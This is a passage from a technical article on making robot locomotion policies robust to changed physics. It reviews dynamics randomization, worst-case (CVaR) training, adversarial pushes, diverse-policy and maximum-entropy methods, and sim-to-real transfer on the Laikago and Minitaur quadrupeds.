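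Heess and colleagues then changed the ground friction, motor strength or slope, or covered the ground in rubble. None of these changes appeared in training, and the policies couldn't observe them. Policies trained on hurdles tended to do better than those trained on flat ground, sometimes notably better.

A plausible explanation is that the policies visited different states during training. A walker that jumps hurdles of different heights lands at different speeds and angles, so it has to practise returning to its gait from many more states than a walker on flat ground. A slippery floor or a weak motor may push it into some of the same states. Heess and colleagues didn't compare the states that the policies visited, so this remains a guess.

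Heess and colleagues compared representative policies rather than averages over many random seeds, and they scaled the returns separately for each condition. The comparison can show which kind of training did better, but little about how well either policy ran. They also tested humanoids on see-saws and with random forces applied to their torsos, but they judged the results, which were moderately good, from videos. They believed richer terrain would probably make policies more robust, but did not claim it would be enough.

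Walkers improved faster on courses where the hurdles grew gradually taller than on courses that mixed low and high ones from the start. A walker trained only on very tall hurdles would almost never clear one by chance, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Training on very wide ranges of mass or motor strength probably causes the same problem.

### Current benchmarks

These experiments used algorithms from 2018 or earlier. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a newer benchmark with more than sixty tasks, including some with the MuJoCo robots. Users can disturb the robot's observations, actions or physics, either during both training and testing or only during testing.

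Gu and colleagues tested OMPO, a 2024 algorithm designed for dynamics that change during training. They varied gravity and wind for the Ant robot, and torso and foot lengths for the Hopper robot. OMPO still performed significantly worse on both robots than when the physics stayed constant.

This result measures something different from the extrapolation score, because the changes were present during training. It shows that OMPO learns less well when the physics keeps changing, but not what happens when a trained hopper suddenly gets a longer foot. Part of the drop in performance may also be unavoidable, since some altered bodies may be slower under any policy.

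Gu and colleagues compared HalfCheetah policies trained with and without noise on the observations or actions. PPO's performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the policy hadn't trained with it. PCRPO, an algorithm that tries to keep a robot within safety limits, did better on Walker2d with noise than without it, so noise during training doesn't always reduce performance.

In another test, a large language model used Ant's state and reward to choose false sensor readings for the robot. These hurt PPO's performance more than random noise from the same range. A policy can therefore score well on average under random disturbances even if a few well-chosen ones would lower its score.

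For this reason, several recent benchmarks measure the worst case. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides six MuJoCo tasks, each with a defined set of allowed physics, for finding policies that do well in the worst part of that set. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) tests each policy on a grid of physics settings and reports both the average and the worst score over ten training runs. It also includes a test in which the physics can change during a run, but only by a small amount at a time.

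The allowed changes have become far larger than in 2018. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) uses these ranges for friction and torso mass:

| Robot | Friction, default | Friction, range | Torso mass, default | Torso mass, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.0 | 0.1–3.0 | 3.53 | 0.1–3.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.4 | 0.1–4.0 | 6.36 | 0.1–7.0 |
| Walker2d | 0.7 | 0.1–4.0 | 3.53 | 0.1–5.0 |

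HalfCheetah's friction can rise to ten times its default, and its torso mass can fall to less than 2% of its default. Hopper's default torso mass is above its range, so a policy trained only on the standard hopper would face a lighter torso in every test. By comparison, Packer and colleagues varied density by 25% in their random version.

With ranges this wide, a very low worst-case score is hard to interpret. It may come from a body that no policy could control, from a range too wide for one fixed policy, or from poor training. In the one-dimensional system, for example, no single k works for every motor strength from 0.1 to 3, although a separate policy for each motor would always succeed. Training a separate policy on the worst body would help to tell these causes apart.

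## Training on the worst cases and against an adversary

Dynamics randomization normally maximizes the average return over all training bodies, and a high average can hide a few bodies on which the robot always falls. A worst-case objective instead looks for the policy π with the highest value of

min over p in P of J(π, p),

where P is the set of allowed bodies and J(π, p) is the return of π on body p. Taken literally, this gives all the weight to the single hardest body. If no policy can control that body, every policy gets about the same score and training has nothing to improve. Practical methods therefore soften the objective. Some train on the worst few percent of runs, and others add a second policy that pushes the robot with forces of limited size.

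### Training on the worst tenth of the runs

A year before the 2017 experiment with linear policies, its lead author had worked on altered bodies. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, presented a method that repeats four steps:

1. Draw 240 bodies from a chosen distribution over mass, friction and other properties.
2. Run the current policy for one episode on each body. The policy can't observe which body it has.
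3. Find Q_ε, the return that separates the worst fraction ε of the runs from the rest.
4. Update the policy with TRPO, using only the runs with a return of Q_ε or less.

The quantity that these steps approximately maximize is the conditional value at risk, the average return R over the worst fraction of cases:

CVaR_ε = E[ R | R ≤ Q_ε ].

With ε = 1, this is the ordinary average, and the method is the same as plain dynamics randomization. As ε shrinks towards zero, the average approaches the worst case.

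Suppose policy A runs once on each of ten bodies and earns 300, 500, 3,400, 3,500, 3,500, 3,600, 3,600, 3,600, 3,700 and 3,700. Policy B earns 2,400, 2,600, 2,800, 2,800, 2,900, 2,900, 2,900, 3,000, 3,000 and 3,100. A has the higher average, 2,940 against 2,840. With ε = 0.2, only each policy's two lowest runs count, so A scores (300 + 500)/2 = 400 and B scores 2,500. An update to policy A would use only the runs that earned 300 and 500.

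The formal objective ranks bodies by their average return, but the algorithm ranks single episodes. If a hopper with an easy body falls by bad luck, that episode also counts among the worst. This may help, because the policy trains on unlucky episodes as well as on difficult bodies.

Starting with a small ε made learning unstable. Updates on poor runs mostly make bad actions less likely, which can restrict exploration before the policy has found any good runs. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore set ε to 1 for the first 100 updates and used the smaller value for the next 100. They also needed an estimate of future reward, fitted only to the runs they kept. Without it, performance fell very quickly after the switch.

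### Hopper with one torso mass and with many

Rajeswaran and colleagues used TRPO to train hopper policies, each on a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9, and then tested them on other masses. None of these policies succeeded at every mass, and even a slightly different mass could make the hopper fall when it tried to move forward. They trained another policy using EPOpt with ε = 0.1, on masses drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, cut off at 3 and 9. It succeeded at almost every mass they tested, and its return barely dropped at any of them. This is mainly a test of interpolation, since the policy had trained on the whole range from 3 to 9.

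The comparison also changes both the variety of bodies and the focus on bad runs. A second experiment separates their effects. It varies Hopper's torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, and tests each policy on a grid of combinations. The table gives the returns.

| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average body | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 | 3,272 |
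| Varied bodies, all runs | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 | 3,604 |
| Worst 50% of runs | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 | 3,567 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 | 3,483 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 | 3,396 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 | 3,083 |

Variety alone raises the mean return by 89%. Training on the worst 10% of runs doesn't raise the mean further, but it more than doubles the 10th percentile of returns, from 1,354 to 2,848. According to Rajeswaran and colleagues, a return above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling. By that standard, policies trained on all runs failed in more than a quarter of the tests (their 25th percentile is 1,928), while those trained on the worst 10% failed in fewer than a tenth.

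This improvement lowers the mean return by 5%. Training on only the worst 5% of runs doubles that reduction and slightly lowers the 10th percentile, perhaps because each update then uses only 12 runs. Training on the worst half gave lower 5th and 10th percentiles than training on all runs, which is hard to explain except by chance. The table doesn't show how much results vary between repeated trainings, so only its large differences are reliable.

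EPOpt also discards most of the episodes it simulates. At ε = 0.1, it trains the policy on 24 out of 240. This is feasible in simulation but would be impractical on a real robot.

### An adversary that pushes

EPOpt requires a list of the properties that may change. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, considered it infeasible to list every way test conditions might differ, so they represented the differences as outside forces. Their method trains two policies together. The runner controls the joints and receives the usual reward r, while the adversary applies forces to the body and receives −r.

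The algorithm improves the runner for a number of updates while keeping the adversary fixed, then improves the adversary while keeping the runner fixed, and repeats the cycle. If the adversary never changed, the runner could learn to resist only that adversary's particular pushes. Both policies are neural networks with two layers of 64 units, trained with TRPO.

The forces the adversary learned for Hopper make physical sense. It pushes the hopper horizontally against its motion while the hopper is in the air, and reduces the foot's grip by counteracting gravity while the foot is on the ground.

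Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with the adversary and 50 without it. The table shows where the forces act and the best policy's return when nothing disturbs the robot.

| Robot | Forces act on | Best return, ordinary training | Best return, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
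| Hopper | foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

The average over all 50 policies was higher with the adversary on all four robots, and on Hopper the results also varied much less between seeds. The large number of seeds makes this stronger evidence than most comparisons of training methods provide.

Pinto and colleagues changed the torso's mass or the friction only after training, then tested the policies. On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, the adversarially trained policies kept more of their return as conditions moved away from the default. The researchers left out Swimmer because changes in mass and friction hardly affected it. When mass and friction changed together, the adversarially trained policies got higher returns on Hopper and HalfCheetah for most combinations. The paper presents these results as curves and heat maps, which show the direction of the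 effect better than its size.

### Why resistance to forces might cover altered mass

A change in mass has the same effect as an extra force. Treat the torso as a block of mass m that the leg pushes upwards with force F. If the mass increases by Δ, the upward acceleration a follows from (m + Δ)a = F − (m + Δ)g, or

ma = F − mg − Δ(a + g).

The heavier torso therefore moves exactly as the original would under an extra downward force of Δ(a + g). For one added kilogram, that force is 9.8 newtons when the torso is still, 19.8 newtons when it accelerates upwards at 10 metres per second squared, and zero in free fall. Pinto and colleagues make a similar argument about friction, which acts like a force at the contact point opposing the motion.

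A policy that earns a certain return against every possible force up to some limit would earn at least that much on any heavier body whose extra force stays below the limit, provided the forces act on the part that changes. Hopper's adversary pushed the foot, but the test changed the torso's mass, and a push on the foot can't exactly reproduce extra weight on the torso. The policy also trained only against the forces its adversary learned, not every possible force. The improvement on Hopper probably has a broader cause, such as the pushes moving the robot into states it rarely visits in ordinary training.

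Adding a push d of at most 0.1 in either direction to the one-dimensional system gives x′ = 1.2x + bu + d. With b = 1, a constant push of 0.1 moves the gentle policy (k = 0.3) out to x = 1, where the reward 1 − x² is zero. The same push moves the firm policy (k = 1.2) only to x = 0.1, where it earns 0.99 per step. The two policies earned practically the same return without pushes, but with pushes the difference is large, so training strongly favours the firm policy.

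But the firm policy is also the one that fails when the motor doubles in strength. The stronger motor has the same effect as an extra push of −1.2x. If x starts at 0.005, that push exceeds the training limit of 0.1 after 16 steps and keeps growing. A policy that resists limited forces can therefore still fail under a change whose effect increases as the robot moves away from its gait.

### What caution costs

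Training a policy for the worst cases may make it do worse under ordinary conditions. EPOpt did 5% worse on Hopper, but the adversarially trained policies did only about 1% worse on Hopper and Swimmer, and 7% to 8% better on the other two robots.

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) formalizes the conflict between performance and robustness for linear systems by including both random noise and a worst-case disturbance of limited average power. Without the worst-case disturbance, the problem is the ordinary linear quadratic regulator, on which Mania and colleagues tested random search. Removing the noise instead gives H∞ control, the branch of control theory that inspired Pinto and colleagues.

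Suppose the one-dimensional policy must minimize x² + u² per step, with b = 1. Under random noise, the best choice is k = 0.79. The firm policy, with k = 1.2, makes x² + u² 25% higher because it uses more effort. But under a constant push, it makes x² + u² 47% lower than k = 0.79 does. No single k is best for both, so the designer must decide how much ordinary performance to give up. Hopper and Walker2d have a very small effort penalty, so on these robots caution is more likely to reduce speed.

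### Unstable training

An adversary can also prevent the runner from learning. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the runner from doing its task. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a system is hard to stabilize, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller. An adversary that is too strong can even make the final policy less robust.

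The problem also appears in very simple systems. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar studied linear systems with quadratic costs and observed that alternating greedily between the two policies' updates can easily destabilize the system. The one-dimensional example illustrates one way this could happen. Under the gentle policy, x shrinks by 10% per step. If the adversary learns to push outwards by 0.15x during its turn, x grows by 5% per step instead. The runner can't respond until its own turn, and by then its experience consists of runs that went out of control.

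Training can also cycle. The runner learns to resist one kind of push, the adversary switches to another, and the runner forgets how to resist the first. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) trains the runner against several adversaries so that it can't specialize against one.

### The Amazon study of changed mass and friction

Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues at Amazon and New York University used a small population of this kind in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, a 2021 workshop paper. They added two adversaries to SAC and picked one at random for each training episode. They wanted the policy to handle changes nobody had specified in advance.

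Their adversary doesn't push particular body parts. It shifts the next state s′ by a small amount δ when SAC computes its target for the value of an action:

y = r + γQ(s′ + δ, a′), with a′ drawn from the policy at s′ + δ.

(SAC's bonus for random actions enters the policy's own update.) The adversary is a linear function of the state and action, trained to make Q(s′ + δ, a′) low. The total size of δ can't exceed e⁻⁵, about 0.0067. Because δ can change every number in the state, it can imitate changes anywhere on the body, including some that no physical force could produce.

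After three million training steps, Stanton and colleagues multiplied all the body masses or all the friction values by a constant and measured the return, with ten seeds per method. Adversarial training improved robustness to both changes on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, with little loss of ordinary return. The best size for δ differed between robots. Adversarial training didn't help on HalfCheetah or Humanoid, where the largest δ that didn't harm ordinary performance produced much the same policy as standard SAC.

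The change in mass is closer to a change in motor strength than to a change in gravity, which is what they compared it to. If every part of a robot becomes twice as heavy, it still falls at the same rate, but the same torque accelerates it roughly half as much. The results therefore probably show how well the policies cope with weak or strong motors.

Stanton and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing δ: the linear adversary, random noise, and a shift in the direction that lowers Q, the estimated value, fastest. The linear adversary improved results more consistently than the other two. The shift based on Q would be ideal if Q were accurate, but they suspect that it leads to states where the estimate is unreliable, so the policy prepares for errors in Q rather than real dangers.

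### Who chooses the disturbances

Each of these methods depends on choices the designer makes before training: the list of properties and their ranges in EPOpt, the location and size of the forces in Pinto and colleagues' method, and the size of δ in the Amazon study. EPOpt with PPO had the highest extrapolation scores on both robots in Packer and colleagues' benchmark, which also varied known physical properties.

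Rajeswaran and colleagues tested what happens when a property that isn't varied in training changes later. They fixed the torso mass at 6 in training and varied only friction, damping and inertia. The resulting policy still worked across a broad range of torso masses, although not as well as one trained on varied masses. So a policy can tolerate changes in a property that was fixed in training if the other properties vary enough.

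They also adjusted the distribution of bodies using data from the robot in the test. After each episode, their method gives a possible body p a new weight,

P(p | run) ∝ P(p) × the product over all steps of P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, p),

so bodies that predict the observed motion well gain weight. EPOpt then trains a new policy on the updated distribution. In one experiment, the true hopper's mass and friction lay far from the initial distribution. The method reached a return above 2,500 after five episodes on that hopper and found a good policy after 11. TRPO without prior training would have needed more than 20,000. This comparison leaves out the simulated episodes, of which EPOpt needs thousands, but on a physical robot only the real ones would be risky. Rajeswaran and colleagues acknowledge that the computation becomes expensive when many properties are unknown.

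Adversarial methods from 2025 still target specific disturbances. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* covers disturbed actions, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* covers disturbed observations. Action robustness should help when a motor is altered, because that has the same effect as disturbing the action. Observation robustness seems less relevant, because training on altered observations did little to help the policies in the relay test.

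### Five policies instead of one

A designer can also keep the training physics unchanged and learn several ways of doing the task. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained five policies, ran each once in the changed environment, and kept the one with the highest return. Their method deliberately produces the kind of variation that arose by accident in Mania and colleagues' humanoids, which learned different gaits depending on the random seed.

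All five policies share one network, which receives a number z from 1 to 5 as an extra input. A second network, the discriminator, estimates from the robot's state which z is in use. Each step then earns the reward

r + 10 × log( q(z|s) / p(z) ),

where q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct z, and p(z) = 1/5. If the discriminator can only guess, the bonus is zero. If it is certain, the bonus is 10 × log 5, or about 16. The walker in these experiments earned about 4.5 per step from its task, so the bonus could easily become more important than running. To prevent this, a policy gets the bonus only while its return is within 10% of what ordinary SAC achieves.

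In the modified tasks, HalfCheetah had to reach a point three metres away, while Walker2d and Hopper earned extra reward for moving faster, up to a target speed. Kumar and colleagues then put an obstacle in the way, applied a force to a joint for five steps, or switched off some of the motors for up to 100 steps. The table shows results under the joint force for one random seed. For each force, it compares the policy that did best without a force to the best of the five policies at that force. HalfCheetah's returns are negative because its reward is minus the distance to the goal.

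| Robot | Force | Policy that was best without a force | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0 | 664 | 664 |
| Hopper | 70 | 376 | 630 |
| Hopper | 90 | 191 | 635 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 894 | 894 |
| Walker2d | 70 | 475 | 514 |
| Walker2d | 90 | 35 | 122 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | −72 | −72 |
| HalfCheetah | 300 | −424 | −223 |
| HalfCheetah | 500 | −670 | −284 |
| HalfCheetah | 900 | −1,283 | −1,238 |

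On Hopper, the choice reduces the loss of return from 71% to 4%. It helps much less on Walker2d, and under the strongest forces in the table, none of the five policies works well on Walker2d or HalfCheetah.

Choosing the best of any five policies would also raise the score, so Kumar and colleagues compared their method with five SAC policies trained without the bonus. Over three seeds, their method was at least as robust in every kind of test. A variant that added a smaller bonus regardless of return did better when the walker's motors failed, somewhat better when it faced an obstacle, and no better in the other tests.

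They also tested adversarial training as Pinto and colleagues designed it. It handled forces and motor failures better than a single SAC policy but did worse with obstacles. Learning to resist pushes may not teach a policy to lift its feet higher. The adversarial method needed five times as many training steps to match SAC's return on the unchanged tasks. Some of the extra steps were probably due to TRPO, which learns more slowly than SAC even without an adversary.

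Kumar and colleagues also proved that, with enough policies, the method is optimal for the worst environment in a certain set. An environment belongs to this set if its best policy would earn nearly the highest return in the training environment and would produce the same runs in both. A wall across one of several paths qualifies, because another path may be almost as short. A heavier torso generally doesn't, because the same torques then move the body differently. The proof requires as many policies as there are nearly optimal ones, which for a running robot is far more than five.

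The robot may fall in several of the five episodes it spends trying out policies. The trials help only if the same change is still present afterwards, so this approach suits a permanently damaged motor better than a single unexpected push.

### Robustness from random actions

Maximum-entropy training needs neither an adversary nor a set of policies. It rewards the policy for keeping its actions random:

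J_ent(π) = E[ the sum over all steps of r(s, a) + αH(π(·|s)) ].

H is the entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its actions in a state, and α sets the size of the bonus. SAC is the best-known algorithm of this kind. Training with the bonus makes the policy try many ways of doing the task, so some may still work after a change. Unlike adding the same noise to every action, the bonus lets the policy act precisely where mistakes would greatly reduce the reward and randomly elsewhere.

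Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a guarantee for altered dynamics. With α = 1 and episodes of T steps, it has the form

lowest J_ent over the altered dynamics, with reward r ≥ T × exp( J_ent in training, with reward r̄ ),

where r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′|s, a). The last term is the entropy of the next state, which measures the randomness in the physics. Maximizing the right-hand side in training therefore raises a lower limit on performance under the worst allowed dynamics.

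The guarantee applies to r, but the algorithm must train on the more pessimistic r̄. The logarithm in r̄ favours steady rewards. For example, a policy that earns 4 on half of its steps and 1 on the rest has a higher average reward than one that always earns 2.4 (2.5 against 2.4), but a lower average logarithm (0.69 against 0.88).

The set of allowed dynamics depends on the policy. A budget limits how much the altered dynamics may differ from the training dynamics on average over the states the policy visits. For discrete actions, the budget is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a larger α should give more robustness.

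The conditions rule out direct application to the standard running tasks. Every reward must be positive, since the logarithm of a negative number is undefined, but HalfCheetah's reward is negative whenever it runs backwards. The entropy of the next state must also be finite, but it is minus infinity in a deterministic simulator with continuous states. Even with random physics, Eysenbach and Levine's worked example excludes any change that shifts the next state without making it more random, as a heavier torso normally would. The difference then counts as infinite and exceeds any budget.

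They acknowledge that r̄ is hard to compute in general and that their set of dynamics differs from the standard ones in robust control. The theorem gives a reason to expect some robustness from entropy, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular hopper can carry an extra kilogram.

Their experiments test the idea more directly. In one, a robot arm inserts a peg into a hole, and a search finds the most harmful shift in the hole's position. With small shifts, both standard and maximum-entropy training succeeded almost every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy worked, and beyond that neither did. In another experiment, a robot pushes a puck to a goal, and the puck jumps to a new position after 20 steps. Only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient was robust to the larger jumps.

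Eysenbach and Levine compared maximum-entropy training with two adversarial methods for robustness to altered masses, using the benchmark tasks from the paper that introduced those methods. Across five seeds, maximum-entropy training with a large entropy coefficient was at least competitive. Eysenbach and Levine stress that small coefficients don't give this robustness.

Other results on running robots are mixed. SAC did best in most of the relay tests, and a bonus for random actions helped Zhao and colleagues' walkers far more than their hoppers. But Raffin and colleagues' SAC policy barely moved a real quadruped. The Amazon study also started from SAC, and the adversary still improved robustness on three of five robots. But Stanton and colleagues kept the entropy coefficient at 0.2, so a larger bonus for random actions might have produced part of this improvement without an adversary.

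## A real quadruped with and without randomized physics

Running a policy on a real robot is a stricter test than changing a simulated torso's mass, because the real robot's physics differs from the simulator's in ways that nobody chose. Many robotics groups prepare policies for this with dynamics randomization. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) instead trained policies on fixed physics and ran them on a Laikago, a four-legged robot made by Unitree. The robot walked, trotted and paced without further learning, although an earlier study with the same robot model had reported that most policies trained on fixed physics failed.

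### The controller

Laikago has three motors in each leg, and every motor command passes through three stages:

1. A reference gait supplies a target angle for each joint. It is only a rough sketch, in which a standing leg holds fixed angles and a swinging leg follows half a sine wave.
2. The policy, a small neural network, adds a correction to each target. It observes the robot's state (apart from horizontal position), the point reached in the gait cycle, the type of gait, the stepping frequency and the desired speed.
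3. A joint controller turns the target into a torque with the same spring-and-damper formula that Raffin and colleagues used, k_p(target angle − actual angle) − k_d(joint velocity).

Xie and colleagues set the stiffness k_p to 40 newton-metres per radian and the damping k_d to 0.5. In training, the policy acted about 40 times per second and the joint controller ran 500 times per second.

The reward depended on how closely the robot followed the reference gait. PPO trained each policy on up to 240 million steps, without pushes, slopes or changes in physics, but it added random noise to the target angles, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 radians. At k_p = 40, this noise amounts to about 3.3 newton-metres of random torque per joint, so the policy had some practice correcting disturbances.

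For the real robot, Xie and colleagues updated the targets every 4 milliseconds instead of every 26, smoothed them with a filter, and estimated the body's velocity from the onboard sensors. When the estimate was biased and the robot drifted, they could add an offset by hand.

### Payloads, delays and slopes

Xie and colleagues increased one perturbation at a time until the robot could no longer stay balanced for ten seconds. They averaged the simulated results over three policies per gait, but tested only one policy per gait on the real robot to protect the hardware.

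| Limit | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass (kg) | 9 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Lowest k_p | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
| Longest delay (ms) | 17 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Sideways push for 5 s (N) | 50 | not measured | 43 | not measured |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The simulator predicted the tolerated delay well and the uphill slope badly. It also overestimated the pacing robot's payload by a factor of 2.5. So the real physics differed from the simulator's, but these policies were robust enough to walk anyway.

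Xie and colleagues argue that randomization was unnecessary because the policies already tolerated larger errors than earlier work had randomized. This is true of mass but not of delay. Earlier work typically varied mass by 20%, and the manufacturer had measured it to within about 5%. The earlier Laikago study randomized delays of up to 40 milliseconds, but these policies failed beyond 17 milliseconds. They succeeded on the robot because its actual delay was under 4 milliseconds.

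### Two design changes that made transfer fail

To explain the failures in the earlier study, Xie and colleagues copied two features of its design. They removed the body's velocity from the pacing policy's inputs and raised k_p for the trotting policy. They raised it to 160 because the earlier study's value of 220 could make their robot unstable. They trained each altered design with and without randomization. The randomized versions varied mass by 20%, inertia by 50%, k_p by 20 either way, and delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds.

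| Policy | Added mass (kg) | Delay (ms) | Push (N) | Uphill | Downhill | On the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, default | 20 | 17 | 43 | 13° | 11° | worked |
| Pace, no velocity | 18 | 12 | 22 | 4° | 7° | failed |
| Pace, no velocity, randomized | 9 | 38 | 13 | 4° | 9° | failed |
| Trot, default | 9 | 17 | 50 | 11° | 6° | worked |
| Trot, k_p = 160 | 18 | 17 | 18 | 10° | 5° | failed |
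| Trot, k_p = 160, randomized | 8 | 41 | 12 | 12° | 1° | failed |

Without the velocity input, the pacing robot couldn't control its sideways motion and often fell sideways. Training with sideways pushes didn't solve this. With the high gain, the trotting robot moved stiffly and sometimes kicked a foot backwards because the policy moved it as if it were already on the ground.

Randomization more than doubled the delay these designs could tolerate, but it halved the payload they could carry, even though mass was one of the randomized properties. The randomized pacing policy also failed when k_p dropped below about 30, although it had trained on gains as low as 20. It evidently never learned to handle its full training range, much like the PPO hoppers in Packer and colleagues' interpolation test.

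Resistance to pushes separated the working designs from the failing ones better than payload did. The two designs that worked on the robot withstood 43 and 50 newtons in simulation, and none of the others withstood more than 22. The high-gain trot looked better than the default trot by payload, but its average payload of 18 kg had a standard deviation of 12 kg. The comparison covers only six designs, but it suggests that a push test in simulation may be a better screen than a payload test.

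### When randomization helped and when it did harm

Randomization helped most clearly with delay. Xie and colleagues trained another policy with the default design, randomizing only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds. It worked with a delay of 32 milliseconds both in simulation and on the robot, where they added the delay artificially. A policy trained without randomization failed when the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds. So randomization can help a great deal when the simulator has a large error of a known kind.

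Randomization wasn't needed on the unmodified robot, and randomizing all four properties under the default design reduced the trot's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the robot. Xie and colleagues conclude that designers should look for the errors that matter and randomize only those.

The evidence that randomization reduces robustness is weaker than the evidence that it reduces speed. The losses in payload and push resistance come from the two designs that failed on the robot with or without randomization. The robustness comparison doesn't include a fully randomized version of the default design, so it's unclear whether that version's slower trot could carry more or climb better.

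### The earlier Laikago study

In *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals*, Peng, Coumans and colleagues (2020) trained the quadruped robot Laikago to copy ten movements, some recorded from a real dog and some created by animators. Their policies also sent target angles to joint controllers. The inputs included the three latest poses and actions but no direct measurement of body velocity.

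The study compared training with fixed physics, with randomized physics, and with randomized physics followed by adaptation on the robot. For adaptation, the policy receives a short code that summarizes the physics of each training episode. Nobody knows the right code for the real robot, so an algorithm tries different codes in about 50 trials of five to ten seconds and gradually favours those with higher returns. The table gives returns on the real robot, where 1 is the highest possible. Each number averages 15 trials, five for each of three policies.

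| Movement | Fixed physics | Randomized | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Trot | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Backwards trot | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Spin | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Side-steps | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Steps in place | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Average of all ten | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Randomization raised the real robot's return on all ten movements but lowered it by 1% to 7% on each of them in simulation with the default physics. The adaptive policies had an average return of only 0.40 before the search for a code, so their advantage came from the trials on the robot.

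The results of the two Laikago studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. Peng and colleagues measured return, whereas Xie and colleagues recorded whether transfer succeeded. In the first study, randomization raised the pacing policy's return from 0.13 to 0.35, a large improvement, but Peng and colleagues still describe the policy as prone to falling. Both studies therefore found that randomization alone didn't make a policy of this design reliable. Both also found that a robot stepping in place, the easiest movement, does almost as well without randomization.

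The ablations by Xie and colleagues make it plausible that the high gain and the missing velocity caused the earlier failures. But they tested each change on a different gait, never tested both together, and used a gain of 160 instead of 220. The studies also used different simulators (PyBullet and Isaac Gym) and different reference movements. A recorded dog's gait may be harder for this robot than one sketched for it.

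### Minitaur and its motors

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had already compared randomization with a better simulator. Their robot was Minitaur, a small quadruped with two motors per leg, and the policy chose target positions for the legs. The team took a Minitaur apart, weighed the pieces and measured the friction in its motors.

The real motors still behaved differently from the simulated ones. PyBullet's built-in position control stays stable at high gains that make real motors oscillate. When Tan and colleagues replaced it with the equations of an ideal motor, the real robot often sank or couldn't lift its feet, because a real motor's torque levels off as the current rises. They added this effect to the simulator, along with the delay between a measurement and the policy's response, which was typically 15 to 19 milliseconds.

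For each training method, the researchers trained 100 trotting controllers, picked the three with the highest simulated returns, and ran each three times on the robot. Controllers trained in the original simulator did badly on the robot, even when their training included random pushes. Controllers trained with pushes in the improved simulator did about as well on the robot as in simulation. Controllers didn't work on the robot if the simulator lacked either the motor model or the delay.

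With the better simulator, randomization did help. Tan and colleagues varied ten properties, including mass, motor strength, delay and battery voltage, and pushed the simulated robot with 130 to 220 newtons for 0.06 seconds every 1.2 seconds. They combined the results for varied physics and pushes because the two had similar effects, which fits the earlier calculation that extra mass acts like an extra force. Controllers trained with randomization had a lower average return across simulated test conditions, but their returns varied less and they transferred better to the real robot. With the best combination, the robot trotted more than three metres without falling in all nine runs.

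The difference in delay between the two robots may explain much of the disagreement with Xie and colleagues. Laikago's delay was far below the 17 milliseconds that its policies tolerated, whereas Minitaur's was about 17 milliseconds. Ignoring Minitaur's delay would have left one of the largest errors in its simulation uncorrected.

The number of inputs a policy has probably matters less than whether the robot needs them to balance and can measure them accurately. Minitaur's policy did better on the real robot when it observed only four numbers (the body's roll and pitch and how fast each was changing) instead of twelve. The inputs that Tan and colleagues removed were motor angles, which the trotting policy could do without because it already had a reference gait. Laikago, by contrast, did worse without its velocity input. Its policy could use sideways velocity to detect a fall in progress.

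### Joint targets instead of torques

In the MuJoCo tasks, the policy commands torques directly. Hopper's torque stays constant for each 8-millisecond step, however the leg moves, while Laikago's joint controller recalculates the torque every 2 milliseconds. At k_p = 40, if something knocks a knee 0.1 radians away from its target, the controller adds 4 newton-metres in the opposite direction before the policy observes the knock.

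The one-dimensional system x′ = 1.2x + bu shows how this kind of feedback can help. Suppose the motor automatically subtracts 0.3x from every command:

x′ = 1.2x + b(u − 0.3x) = (1.2 − 0.3b)x + bu.

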